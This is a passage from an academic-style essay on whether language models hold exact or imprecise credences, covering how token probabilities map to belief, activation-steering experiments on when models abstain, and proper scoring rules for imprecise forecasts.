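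The third technique uses output probabilities directly, so it needs a rule for connecting tokens with propositions, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. The probability of "yes" alone leaves out other ways of assenting. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting doesn't account for the probability that goes to irrelevant tokens. Hofweber and colleagues correct for this by dividing the total for assent by the combined total for assent and dissent. Keeling and Street reject this formula too, because "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such phrases deliberately, to test whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. But that doesn't answer Keeling and Street's further objection that two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities.

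### Later evidence from editing confidence

Later experiments provide some of what Keeling and Street found missing. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions from stated probabilities, which suggests that different measurements can track the same thing. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, steering changed models' predictions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which studies when models choose not to answer.

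Four models were given 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did. For Gemma 3 27B, subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases gave a pattern that was then added to or subtracted from the model's activations. Without this intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Subtracting the pattern at full strength raised the rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

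This needs careful interpretation, because reducing the margin system's margin would make it trade more often without changing its credence. Kumaran and colleagues attributed about 67% of the effect to a redistribution of confidence and 26% to a different policy for using it. But their measure of redistribution included the fall in the probability of the abstention token. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when that token was the most probable. The measure was therefore partly a measure of the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

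The prices at which the model would buy and sell a bet on its answer would better distinguish belief from policy. If adding the pattern raised both prices, it would be acting like an edit to a credence. If it narrowed the gap between them, it would be acting on the margin or on the width of a credal set.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied. GPT-4o's earlier confidence continued to predict its choices, but it didn't apply the instructions literally. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of about 46%. So the same quantity affected decisions under many thresholds, as a credence should, but a strong tendency towards caution affected them too.

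A single number did not fully capture the models' confidence. Token probabilities and confidence stated in words were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict abstention in all four models. In Gemma, activations just before the answer contained information about both. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder found that a second hidden number added almost nothing. The results may differ because most of their models reasoned before answering, while most of these four answered immediately.

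The additional information could be the width of a credal set, but it could also be a second, less accurate estimate of the same probability, or a measure of how much evidence the model has. To show that it was a width, an experimenter would have to edit it and find that the model's buying and selling prices for a bet moved apart while their midpoint stayed the same.

### Rewards for exact forecasts

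Training might provide a more general reason to expect sharp credences, because there are simple ways to reward honest exact forecasts. Under one version of the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability of x for lateness receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the shipment is late and 1 − x² if it is on time. If the forecaster's credence is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting x = p. A rule that makes the honest report uniquely best is called *strictly proper*.

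If a forecaster has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 and must report one number, no report is uniquely honest, because each number in the range is best according to some member of the set. To get the highest guaranteed expected score, the forecaster should report 0.5, which scores 0.75 whatever happens. A forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.5 would give the same report.

Letting forecasters report ranges to solve this requires a rule for scoring ranges. Suppose the report "0.4 to 0.7" scores 0.74 whether or not the shipment is late. Reporting exactly 0.5 scores 0.75 in both cases, so nobody has a reason to report the range. If the range scores 0.76 instead, a forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.5 gets a higher score by pretending to be imprecise.

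Making the payment depend on the outcome doesn't help. If the range pays 0.80 when the shipment is late and 0.60 when it is on time, an exact report of 0.6 pays 0.84 and 0.64. More generally, whenever a range pays so little that no forecaster with an exact credence would choose it, some exact report pays more in both cases. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, report that no real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper.

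Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem that the three published in 2012 to argue that Joyce must give up one of two views. One is that credences are rational or irrational because of how close they are to the truth, and the other is that sets of probability functions should represent them. Hofweber and colleagues apply Joyce's accuracy argument to language models trained to be truthful, so a similar conflict arises for anyone who also wants such models to have imprecise credences. Even if the conflict showed that a model *ought* to have sharp credences, an actual model might not have them.

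The theorem also does not rule out more elaborate rewards. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reach the same impossibility result when the forecaster knows nothing about how someone will use the forecast. They then let the decision-maker say how it might turn a range into a decision. In a simplified version, the retailer promises to toss a coin after receiving the delivery system's range, and to score the lower end on heads and the upper end on tails. If the system evaluates the lower end's score with its lowest probability and the upper end's score with its highest, it does best by reporting 0.4 to 0.7.

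The coin toss is needed because, if the retailer always used the midpoint, an exact report of 0.55 would earn the forecaster as much as the honest range. But the scheme works only if the forecaster uses the announced rules to evaluate its own report. A system that instead maximised its lowest expected payment overall would still report 0.5. The framework of Singh and colleagues also treats sets with the same convex hull as equivalent, so it could not distinguish the set {0.1, 0.9} from the whole interval [0.1, 0.9].

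How far these results apply to a language model depends on what its training scored. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model for giving high probability to the token that comes next. Any fixed collection of text has definite frequencies, so each context that the model can distinguish has a best exact prediction. This is a good reason to expect exact internal quantities for matters that recur often and affect the text, as in the experiments with small transformers. There is less reason to expect an exact credence about a particular shipment, because training may never have scored a forecast about anything similar.

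Rewarding a system for exact reports doesn't guarantee that it has exact beliefs. It could keep a credal set and learn a rule for producing one number from it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes systems built to output credal sets. They keep the different probabilities from several fine-tuned versions of a model instead of averaging them.

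Training on trades could more directly affect a gap between a system's buying and selling prices. If 55% of similar shipments are late, a system that refuses to buy the contract at 45 gives up an average gain of 10. Over many such contracts, rewarding profit tends to narrow the gap. But if the sellers in training often know where the lorry is, refusing to trade may be more profitable than trading, and the same reward may preserve or widen the gap.

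Where a gap between prices survives training, the reward can't determine what produces it, because the margin system and the bounds system earn the same amount for the same trades. One arrangement may be easier for a network to learn, but researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out which it had learned. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a system's credence is sharp for quantities that training has often scored against clear outcomes. The presumption is weak when the system has only a vague remark about one unfamiliar shipment, and a persistent gap that known-chance controls can't explain should then be enough to overturn it.
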